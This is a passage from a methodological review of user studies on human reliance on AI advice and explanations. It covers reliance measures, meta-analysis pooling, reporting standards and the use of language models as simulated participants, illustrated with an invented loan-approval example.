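A sequential protocol gives researchers more information, but it may change the behaviour they want to measure. A loan officer who has already clicked "approve" may stick with that answer because changing it feels like admitting a mistake. Fogliato et al. found that people who gave a provisional diagnosis rarely revised it when the AI disagreed. If this happens often, a sequential study will underestimate how much people rely on the AI when its advice is on the screen from the start.

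Asking for a first answer can also make people think harder about the case. Researchers sometimes encourage this deliberately with "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait or ask for the advice, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. So a sequential study of explanations may include a mild form of cognitive forcing in every group. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but an explanation might have a larger or smaller effect on people who had not thought about the case first.

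A possible compromise is to collect all first answers before showing any advice. Participants could judge 20 applications alone and then judge the same 20 again with the AI. By the second round, they may have forgotten some of their first answers and feel less committed to them. But their opinion of an application may also change between rounds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

If the bank's software will show the recommendation next to each file, a concurrent study with a comparison group that has no AI gives a more realistic estimate of the effect on decisions. A sequential study is more useful for finding out when people change their minds. Reviewers should code which protocol a study used, even if it reports only accuracy, because the same explanation may work differently under each.

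### Where the competing definitions come from

The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) noted that definitions of appropriate reliance vary across the literature. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, trace the disagreement to two older research traditions.

Automation researchers studied pilots and machine operators, among others. In this tradition, people rely on a system when they follow it, so over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. The agreement fraction and the traditional view come from this definition.

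Psychologists who study advice use a "judge-advisor system", in which a judge makes an estimate, hears from an advisor and then makes a final estimate. Some researchers in this field argue that reliance is visible only when the advice differs from the judge's first opinion. If a loan officer decides to reject an application and the AI then recommends rejection too, her final decision to reject doesn't show whether the AI influenced her. This reasoning leads to the switch fraction and to Schemmer et al.'s measures.

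The advice tradition also offers a measure for numerical answers, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant can safely borrow $10,000. The AI recommends $20,000, and she settles on $14,000. The weight of advice is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4, meaning she moved 40% of the way towards the AI's recommendation. The April 2026 review prints this fraction upside down, which would give 2.5 here and require dividing by zero for someone who ignored the advice. A reviewer who recalculates results should therefore check formulas against an older source.

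Eckhardt and colleagues call the research "rather chaotic and unstructured". According to the 2026 review, their survey covers literature up to 2023, the year both the appropriateness and the dominance view appeared. The newer review adds counts of the studies that use each view. Studies are evenly split between the traditional and appropriateness views, which suggests that researchers still haven't settled on a definition.

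### A criticism from decision theory

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. In the invented data, for example, participants were right in 60% of cases before they saw the advice and in 71% afterwards. They would have been right in 80% if they had accepted every recommendation, so they should have followed the AI more. But the traditional measures show 70% over-reliance and only 19% under-reliance, so a researcher might conclude that people need to be more sceptical of the AI. If the rejection rates for correct and wrong advice then rose equally, people's decisions would get worse.

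The usual definition also depends on how a decision turns out. Suppose a loan officer is 60% sure that an applicant will repay. The AI recommends rejection, and in such cases it is right nine times out of ten. She follows it, but the applicant would have repaid. Under the usual definition, she over-relied, although she made the best choice given what she knew. Fok and Weld call this standard "outcome-graded" and propose a "strategy-graded" one, which compares how likely the person and the AI were to be right.

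Guo and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. They treat the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation as two pieces of advice, between which a decision-maker has to choose. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI recommendation | AI recommendation ≠ own recommendation)

In the example, this is 19 / 40 = 47.5%, the same as the switch fraction. This definition adds a standard for judging whether 47.5% is too high or too low. The appropriate level is how often an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI, knowing how likely each recommendation is to be right given everything in the file. Following the AI more often than this is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

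The AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker would reject its advice only where it was more likely wrong than right. Such cases can make up at most half of the disagreements, since otherwise the AI couldn't be right in three quarters of them. The appropriate level of reliance is therefore at least 50%, whatever clues the files contain, and the participants under-relied on the AI.

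### Too little reliance or the wrong cases

People can lose accuracy by following the AI too rarely or too often, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two kinds of loss by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same number of AI recommendations but chooses the best ones to accept. The table applies this benchmark to the example, assuming that the ideal decision-maker can always tell whether the participant or the AI is right and that all errors are equally serious.

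| Way of deciding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Own first decisions only | 60% |
| Follow the AI in 19 random disagreements | 69.5% |
| Participants' final decisions | 71% |
| Follow the AI in the 19 best disagreements | 79% |
| Always follow the AI | 80% |
| Follow the AI in exactly the 30 disagreements where it is right | 90% |

The 11-point gap between 90% and 79% is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The 8-point gap between 79% and 71% is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together, here 90 − 80 = 10 points. They also calculate losses in payoffs rather than right answers, so a bank could give more weight to an unpaid loan than to a lost customer.

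A designer could try to reduce the reliance loss by telling people how accurate the AI is, but reducing the discrimination loss requires helping them recognize the cases in which the AI tends to fail. The authors acknowledge that an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

They reanalysed three published experiments:

- **Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan):** The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing that people and AI do better together.
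- **Law school admission questions (Bansal et al.):** People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal et al. suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI too often, but this cost them very little. They lost much more by accepting its advice on the wrong questions.
- **Predicting rearrest (Fogliato et al.):** The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between sequential and concurrent advice. In the reanalysis, the reliance loss was lower when people gave a first answer, while the discrimination loss was slightly higher.

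The third result matters for the choice of protocol because asking for a first answer may bring people closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them recognize the AI's mistakes. One experiment is weak evidence for this, especially since the difference in discrimination was small.

The second result is probably the most useful for research on explanations. If people accept the wrong recommendations, a general warning to trust the AI less won't help much, but an explanation that shows where the AI tends to be wrong might.

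### Limits of the decision-theoretic measure

The 90% benchmark assumes that somebody could tell from the file which recommendation is right. No loan officer can do this, because some applicants lose their jobs for reasons that no file could predict. When nearly every case is unique, Guo and colleagues can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases, so they calculate two limits for the benchmark. The upper limit treats outcomes as predictable, and the lower limit groups similar cases. They use the upper limit for their main results and report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

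Scaling the losses can also cause problems when the AI is much better than people, as in the hotel study. The possible gain from working together is then close to zero. Dividing by such a small number makes the losses look very large, and a slight change in the estimate can shift them a lot. The unscaled losses are easier to interpret in such cases.

The framework requires a choice between two recommendations, so it doesn't cover the loan officer who settled on $14,000. Eckhardt and colleagues consider the definition theoretically sound but doubt that it reflects what researchers have meant by reliance. Their doubt matters for a review because researchers who report "over-reliance" almost certainly don't mean a deviation from an ideal decision-maker's reliance level.

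Reviewers will also rarely have the data to calculate it, because they would need every participant's decisions and the details of each case. The reanalysis of the three experiments used data that the original researchers provided, but many published papers contain only group averages.

### Choosing and recording a measure

Which measure is best depends on the question:

| Question | Useful measure |
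|---|---|
| How many of the AI's mistakes end up in the final decisions? | Traditional over-reliance |
| How often does advice correct people, and how often does it mislead them? | RAIR and RSR |
| How far do people move towards a numerical recommendation? | Weight of advice |
| Should people follow this AI more often or less often? | Reliance level compared with the appropriate level |
| Do people follow the AI in the wrong cases? | Discrimination loss, or RAIR and RSR together |

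RAIR and RSR seem the best choice for most experiments on explanations if the protocol is sequential. They require no assumptions about an ideal decision-maker, and together they show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Traditional over-reliance and under-reliance are the practical choice for concurrent studies, as long as the researchers also include a group without AI.

Raees and Papangelis recommend a common framework and suggest that it could focus on cases in which the person's first decision and the AI's advice differ in correctness. This would make sequential studies easier to compare, but it would leave out every study with concurrent advice.

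Even without such a framework, reviewers can calculate every measure in the table of formulas for any two-option task if a paper or its published data give the number of decisions in each of the eight combinations. For a concurrent study, four counts are enough to calculate the measures it allows. Where a paper reports only a percentage, the reviewer should record its numerator and denominator in words, such as "wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice", and not just the name of the measure.

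Reporting these numbers separately for the first and second half of the session would also help. Most studies average over all decisions, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely examined how reliance changes over time. A participant who accepts everything at first and becomes selective after noticing a few mistakes could have the same RAIR and RSR as someone who guesses throughout.

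## Judging whether the studies can be pooled

After coding the studies, reviewers can decide whether to combine the results in a meta-analysis. Pooling makes sense only if the studies made the same comparison and measured comparable outcomes. The papers must also report enough numbers to calculate an effect size, and each subgroup the reviewers want to compare must contain enough studies.

### The numbers behind an effect size

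A meta-analyst needs the mean, standard deviation and number of participants in each condition for an average score, but only two counts per condition for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a participant noticed a faulty recommendation.

Papers often leave out the standard deviation but give another figure, such as the standard error, from which readers can calculate it. If 25 people judged an average of 30 loan applications correctly, with a standard error of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.8 × √25 = 4. An improvement of 2 applications is then an effect size of 2 / 4 = 0.5. A meta-analyst who mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would calculate 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 instead.

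Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, calculated missing standard deviations from standard errors, confidence intervals and published data. When a paper showed its results only in a graph, they asked its authors for the numbers, and if nobody answered, they read the values off the graph with software. Leaving out the estimated values barely changed their main result, so careful reconstruction seems better than discarding the studies.

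Some outcomes can't be converted to effect sizes. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust with surveys and 30 used interviews or observation. Interviews don't produce a mean or standard deviation, so the usual formulas can cover at most the 60 survey studies. Even those may not make the same comparison, since only 18 of the 90 studies explored interface design for explainability, while 17 dealt with data governance and ethics.

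One experiment can also supply many effect sizes that depend on one another. If ten groups see different explanations and share a comparison group that happens to do badly, all ten explanations will look good. With groups of equal size, the average of the ten differences is only about as precise as 1.8 independent comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which splits each observed effect into four parts:

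effect = overall average + deviation of the experiment + deviation within the experiment + sampling error

Their 370 effect sizes come from 106 experiments, and the smaller number is the better guide to how much independent evidence they had.

### Four conditions to compare

A study can answer a question about explanations only if it includes the right comparison. The table adds invented average scores for the loan study.

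| Condition | Average out of 40 | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 26 | Whether the AI helps people at all |
| AI alone | 32 | Whether the bank would do better to let the AI decide |
| Person with advice only | 28 | What the explanation adds to the advice |
| Person with advice and explanation | 30 | Anything about the explanation |

With a standard deviation of 4, people with explanations are 0.5 standard deviations ahead of those with advice only, 1.0 ahead of people working alone and 0.5 behind the AI. All three figures are correct, but their average of 0.33 doesn't measure the difference from any one of these baselines.

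Published meta-analyses use different baselines. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared decisions made with explanations to decisions made with AI predictions alone, and found no effect on people's performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used data from 4,589 participants to compare XAI-supported decisions with unaided ones. That comparison measures the advice and the explanation together, so any improvement could come entirely from the advice.

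The AI-alone condition usually takes the least work, because it needs no participants. If everyone in the loan study sees the same 40 recommendations, the researcher only has to count how many are right. It takes more work when the AI writes text, because someone has to grade what the AI produces on its own. This may be why the condition is rare in research on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments in which people worked with generative AI, and only 171 (9%) had results for the AI alone.

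In a sequential protocol, the first decisions can stand in for the person-alone condition, though imperfectly, because people may improve simply by looking at a case twice. A separate group that decides twice without advice would show how much of the improvement comes from the second look.

Comparing a human-AI team with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, slightly biases the result against the team. Suppose people and the AI are equally good, with a true average of 30, and the person-alone group has 16 members. By chance, the group's average will typically be off by about 1. The meta-analyst uses the group's average when it is above 30 and the AI's when it isn't, so the baseline averages about 30.4. A team that is exactly as good as either partner would then appear 0.1 standard deviations worse. The bias shrinks as the group gets larger, or when one partner is clearly better.

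### A mostly empty table

The 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed sound like plenty for a meta-analysis. But suppose a reviewer wanted to compare them by explanation type (the four named types and "other"), outcome group, task group and kind of participant (lay or expert). Using the nine task groups from Lai and colleagues, this gives

5 × 4 × 9 × 2 = 360 cells.

If each paper went into one cell, the average would be 97 / 360 = 0.27 papers per cell. This is only an illustration, because it combines the schemes of two reviews that cover different sets of papers.

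If the papers were spread at random, about 275 cells would be empty, 74 would contain one paper and 11 would contain two or more. Real studies cluster around popular designs, so a few cells would be fuller and even more would be empty. Counting a paper once for each outcome group it belongs to raises the total only to 143 entries, or 0.4 per cell. The table also leaves out the AI's accuracy and the protocol, and coding the protocol as sequential or concurrent would double the number of cells.

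Pooling also requires a comparison of performance with and without explanations, and only 11 of the 97 papers are listed as making it, which is barely one per task group.

Reviewers can merge categories to get more papers per cell. Dropping the task groups would leave 40 cells with a mean of 2.4 papers each, but the pooled results would then combine studies with tasks as different as alien medicine and bail decisions.

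No fixed number of studies makes a subgroup large enough. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped subgroups with fewer than three effect sizes or fewer than two experiments. These are minimums for doing the calculation and don't make the result reliable. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. The 95% confidence interval for that subgroup ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work this way could have been clearly harmful or very useful.

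### Design features that occur together

A meta-analyst can test whether a design feature, called a moderator in this context, goes along with larger or smaller effects. This fails when two features always occur together. Suppose a corpus contains these studies:

| | Medical images | Loan tables |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 studies, average effect 0.1 | None |
| Lay participants | None | 10 studies, average effect 0.4 |

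Explanations seem to help experts less, but they also seem to help less with medical images. If expertise changes the effect by *a* and images change it by *b*, the data show only that *a* + *b* = −0.3. Expertise could account for all or none of the difference, and ten more studies of each kind would not separate the two effects.

One study of lay people with medical images would help more. If its effect were 0.15, the change from loan tables to images would be −0.25 for lay people, leaving −0.05 for expertise. But both estimates would depend on a single study and on the assumption that images make the same difference to experts as to lay people.

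In the 2026 meta-analysis, the AI's strength relative to people overlaps with the type of task. Compared with working unaided, people gained more from AI support when the AI was better at the task than they were. The AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, whereas people and AI did about equally well at creating content. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator in a separate model and warn that such models can't isolate each moderator's independent contribution.

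An experiment that changes one feature and keeps the rest constant is much more informative. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe one by Cabrera et al. that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) the same across three tasks. For fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. For photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%, which was better than people or the AI alone. A different interface or a more accurate AI cannot explain this difference, but the two tasks differ in more than how good people are at them.

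### What the screening left over

The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues show how few papers survive the selection.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Studies from January 2020 to June 2023 | Database search in June 2026, then citation searches until October |
| Records found | 5,126 | 15,495 |
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
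| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |

The 2024 paper included only studies that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Studies also had to report the experimental design, the number of participants per condition and a standard deviation or enough information to calculate one. A typical XAI experiment that compares advice with and without explanations would be excluded if no participants worked without the AI, however well the researchers had run it.

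In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues no longer required experiments to report how the AI performed alone, a requirement that would have left them with 54 of their 451 experiments. Their new criteria exclude simple predictive models, rule-based aids and simulated AI, which rules out many of the loan and recidivism experiments in the mapping reviews. This larger meta-analysis is therefore poor evidence about charts that explain a conventional model.

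Language models screened the records and extracted the data in 2026, and a model from another company audited samples of their work. The auditor agreed with 90% of 30 screening decisions and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. Even with no errors in that sample, up to about 10% of all the extracted papers could contain one. The screening sample is also too small to show reliably how many studies were missed. If the screening model had wrongly rejected only 2% of the 13,092 records, about 260 potentially relevant papers would be missing, and a check of about 25 rejections could easily find none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits.

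The meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues is much smaller. According to *Explain To Decide*, 44 studies from 9 papers met their criteria. That is an average of nearly five studies per paper, so many of the studies are probably not independent.

### Explanations as a moderator

Schemmer and colleagues examined data type as a moderator. *Explain To Decide* summarizes their result as XAI being more effective for text than for tables, while their abstract says more generally that "human-AI decision-making" tends to yield better performance on text. The more general claim could be true even if explanations add nothing, since people might do better with AI advice on text anyway. Unless some papers used both kinds of data, one side of the comparison contains at most four papers.

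In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues coded 11 possible moderators:

- publication date, preregistration and experimental design
- type of data, type of task and task output
- type of AI, presence of an explanation and presence of a confidence score
- type of participant and performance measure

The type of task and the relative strength of the person and the AI were associated with how well the team did compared with the better partner alone, but the presence of an explanation and the type of participant were not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some features matter only in combination, such as explanations with a certain type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

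They concluded that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations. The evidence is too weak to support this, because the studies with and without explanations also differed in tasks and participants, which could hide a benefit or create one. In the 2026 meta-analysis, however, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone (p = 0.002), and crowd workers benefited less than other participants. But that result has the same weakness, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of moderators they tested.

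Comparing advice with and without explanations in the same experiment avoids most of this problem. Schemmer and colleagues' approach is therefore better suited to testing whether explanations help, even though their corpus is far smaller.

The effects in both of the larger meta-analyses also vary widely. Depending on the comparison, 93% to 98% of the variation among effect sizes is not due to sampling error, so a designer can't predict much about the next system from the pooled average alone.

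### Deciding against pooling in advance

Ronckers, Conijn and Snijders (2024), in *Comparing Implementations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using End-User Evaluations*, ruled out a meta-analysis in the protocol for their review because they expected the studies to be too dissimilar. This expectation was reasonable because they planned to include both qualitative and quantitative studies, from any application domain and with any outcome.

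Still, the corpus might contain a dozen similar experiments, for example on whether feature-based or counterfactual explanations lead to more correct decisions. A better rule would be to pool the results if at least five experiments make the same comparison with the same kind of outcome, and otherwise to describe them. The number is debatable, but choosing it beforehand stops reviewers from pooling only when they like the result.

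A narrative synthesis doesn't remove the problem of dissimilar studies either, because readers of a long table of results will probably roughly average them themselves. Ronckers and colleagues also did not plan to assess confidence in the overall evidence, since they would not run a meta-analysis, but readers of a narrative summary need that assessment just as much. The protocol does include sample sizes, effect sizes and the AI's accuracy among the data to extract, so someone else could pool a suitable subset of the studies later.

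### What participants need to know

Two studies with the same task and outcome may still have given participants different problems to solve. Imagine a loan file that indicates a 70% chance of repayment. If each correct decision earns one point, the best choice is to approve. But if a repaid loan earns the bank $1 and an unpaid one loses $5, approval has an expected value of

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −$0.80,

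so the best choice is to reject. A participant who thinks like a banker will then do badly in a study that counts correct decisions. If the AI recommended approval, the researcher might even report her rejection as under-reliance.

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can call a participant's decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score their answers. They also need some idea of how common each outcome is and how the AI's advice relates to it, which they could get from past cases with known results.

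When participants know all this, researchers can look for the source of a mistake. In the loan study, a participant may misjudge how many applicants repay, misread the explanation, adjust their opinion too little after reading it, or make a poor choice given what they believe. A clearer chart could fix the misreading but probably not the poor choice.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments from Lai and colleagues' survey. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of these gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and the remaining 4 were described too vaguely to tell. Hullman and colleagues write that "at best" over 70% of the studies fell short, but that figure includes the 4 unclear ones. The 25 that clearly fell short make up 64% of the 39.

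Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly used the same rule for paying participants and evaluating them. The experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so newer ones may do so more often.

A study that doesn't meet this strict standard can still support a weaker claim. If researchers randomly assign people to conditions and those given explanations make more correct decisions, the explanations probably caused the improvement. A meta-analyst can pool such differences in accuracy, but should be more careful with conclusions about bias or over-reliance.

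Experts may need the information even more than lay people do. A loan officer who knows that 5% of her customers default will approve most applications. If the researcher picked 20 good and 20 bad applicants without telling her the split, she will look far too generous.

### A reporting list for new studies

Most of the gaps that reviewers struggle with would cost researchers little to fill.

| What to report | Why a later reviewer needs it |
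|---|---|
| Results for every condition, including the AI alone on the cases shown | To choose which conditions to compare |
| People assigned, excluded and analysed in each condition | To weight the study and notice uneven exclusions |
| Mean and standard deviation between participants, plus the correlation between conditions in a within-subjects design | To calculate an effect size and its precision |
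| Counts for all eight combinations of right and wrong first decision, advice and final decision | To calculate most of the competing reliance measures |
| AI accuracy on the cases shown and as stated to participants | To compare studies at the same accuracy |
| Domain knowledge and AI knowledge, measured separately | To see whom the result applies to |
| Screenshots of the task and explanation, and every questionnaire item | To code the study without guessing |
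| Payment, scoring rule and what participants knew about the cases | To separate mistakes from different goals |
| The main outcome chosen before the study | To separate planned tests from lucky ones |

The eight counts are probably the most useful addition for research on reliance, because they would let reviewers choose among the definitions that Raees and Papangelis compared instead of accepting the one the original researchers chose.

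Counts for a whole condition don't show how much participants differ, so researchers should publish the eight numbers for each participant. A meta-analyst could then calculate the standard deviation of most reliance measures. For 200 participants, the file would contain 1,600 numbers.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly proposed shared benchmark tasks, common guidelines for payment and an open database of raw results. Shared tasks would produce more comparable studies to pool, but if most studies used the same loan dataset, for example, researchers could learn little about other tasks. A handful of tasks from different domains, including some suitable for experts, would be a sensible compromise.

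### Better studies and the price of experts

In their 2025 position paper, Pičulin and colleagues criticize user studies for poor reproducibility, missing discussion of limitations and low fidelity to real users and settings, as well as for the missing baselines and placebo explanations. Besides better reporting, they call for higher methodological standards, less reliance on evaluation without people, and more recognition from the AI community for good user studies.

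Some of these demands, such as publishing materials and discussing limitations, take little extra work. Others require many more participants. A loan study with a placebo needs four groups: no AI, advice only, advice with a placebo and advice with a real explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the researcher needs about 64 people per group, or 256 across all four. For one-hour sessions, crowd workers at an assumed $12 per hour would cost about $3,100. Loan officers at $100 per hour would cost $25,600, and it may be hard to recruit that many.

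Meeting Hullman and colleagues' requirements would take more of the experts' time, because they would spend part of the session studying past cases and the scoring rule. If every study had to meet all these requirements, researchers might run fewer studies with experts, or replace experts with lay people.

Researchers can spread the requirements over several studies instead. A large experiment with lay people can include the placebo to test whether an explanation's content matters. A smaller one with loan officers can then compare advice with and without the explanation, using their first decisions as an approximate baseline. This reserves the officers' time for the question only they can answer, though it doesn't prove that the placebo result applies to them.

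Several teams could also plan to pool their results from the start. Four banks with 32 loan officers each could run the same two-group experiment and together reach 64 people per group. A meta-analysis of these four studies would avoid the usual problems of different tasks, different outcomes and missing numbers.

### Language models as stand-in participants

Simulating the participants would be cheaper still. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five published user studies to 14 language models that can also process images. They mostly asked whether the models would rank explanations in the same order as people had.

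They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average over all models and studies was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

| Adapted study | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating film recommendations | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Learning to predict outcomes | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Classifying people's income with AI advice | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
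| Improving a model by changing its training data | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

These numbers look better than they are because three of the studies compare only three conditions. Without ties, the correlation in those studies can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order would give a positive value half the time. A value of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions are swapped. If these are the top two, the model has ranked the wrong condition first. In the income study, 9 of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5.

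The loan-rejection result shows that the models, like the human participants in general, were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes, but it doesn't directly compare the two groups.

The human rankings are uncertain too. In the learning study, people answered 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% of the questions correctly under the three conditions. Another group might well produce a different order, but Kenny and colleagues treated the rankings as fixed when they calculated their confidence intervals.

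A model standing in for human participants can rank two conditions correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 28 without an explanation and 30 with one, while the model scores 35 and 36. Its errors are 7 and 6 points, and because they differ by less than the human gap of 2 points, the order stays the same. If the model instead scored 36 and 35, its errors would be 8 and 5 points, and that 3-point difference would reverse the order. Models are therefore most likely to get the order wrong when two explanations have similar effects, which is when researchers most need a careful test.

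Running the models more often doesn't solve this. With 100 responses, the models reproduced 93.4% of the pairwise orderings from their full data, and with 300 they reproduced 96.7%. These figures measure how stable the models' answers are, not how closely they match people's.

Some tasks are also too easy for the models. In a text-classification version of the reliance study, the models did so well without advice that explanations could hardly improve their performance. Kenny and colleagues openly report that they moved that version to an appendix and used the income task for their main analysis, but this choice probably makes the average agreement look somewhat better.

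Simulated participants can't supply data missing from a meta-analysis. The study mainly tested rankings, but an effect size requires realistic differences between conditions and a realistic spread between people. Repeated answers from one model vary for different reasons than answers from 200 people with different knowledge and attention. If the simulated answers vary less, dividing by their standard deviation will inflate the effect size.

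The evidence is also weak for professionals, where stand-ins would save the most money. Only the study on improving a model originally used professionals (70 healthcare workers). In that study, just 5 of the 14 models had confidence intervals entirely above zero, and two fairly recent models had negative correlations. Kenny and colleagues found that models had trouble interpreting the information and using feedback from earlier attempts.

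Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to complement user testing, not replace it. A researcher with ten versions of an explanation could use several models to look for confusing instructions and choose a few versions for a pilot with people. But if the models score two versions similarly, the researcher should keep both, because the one the models ranked second may be better for loan officers.
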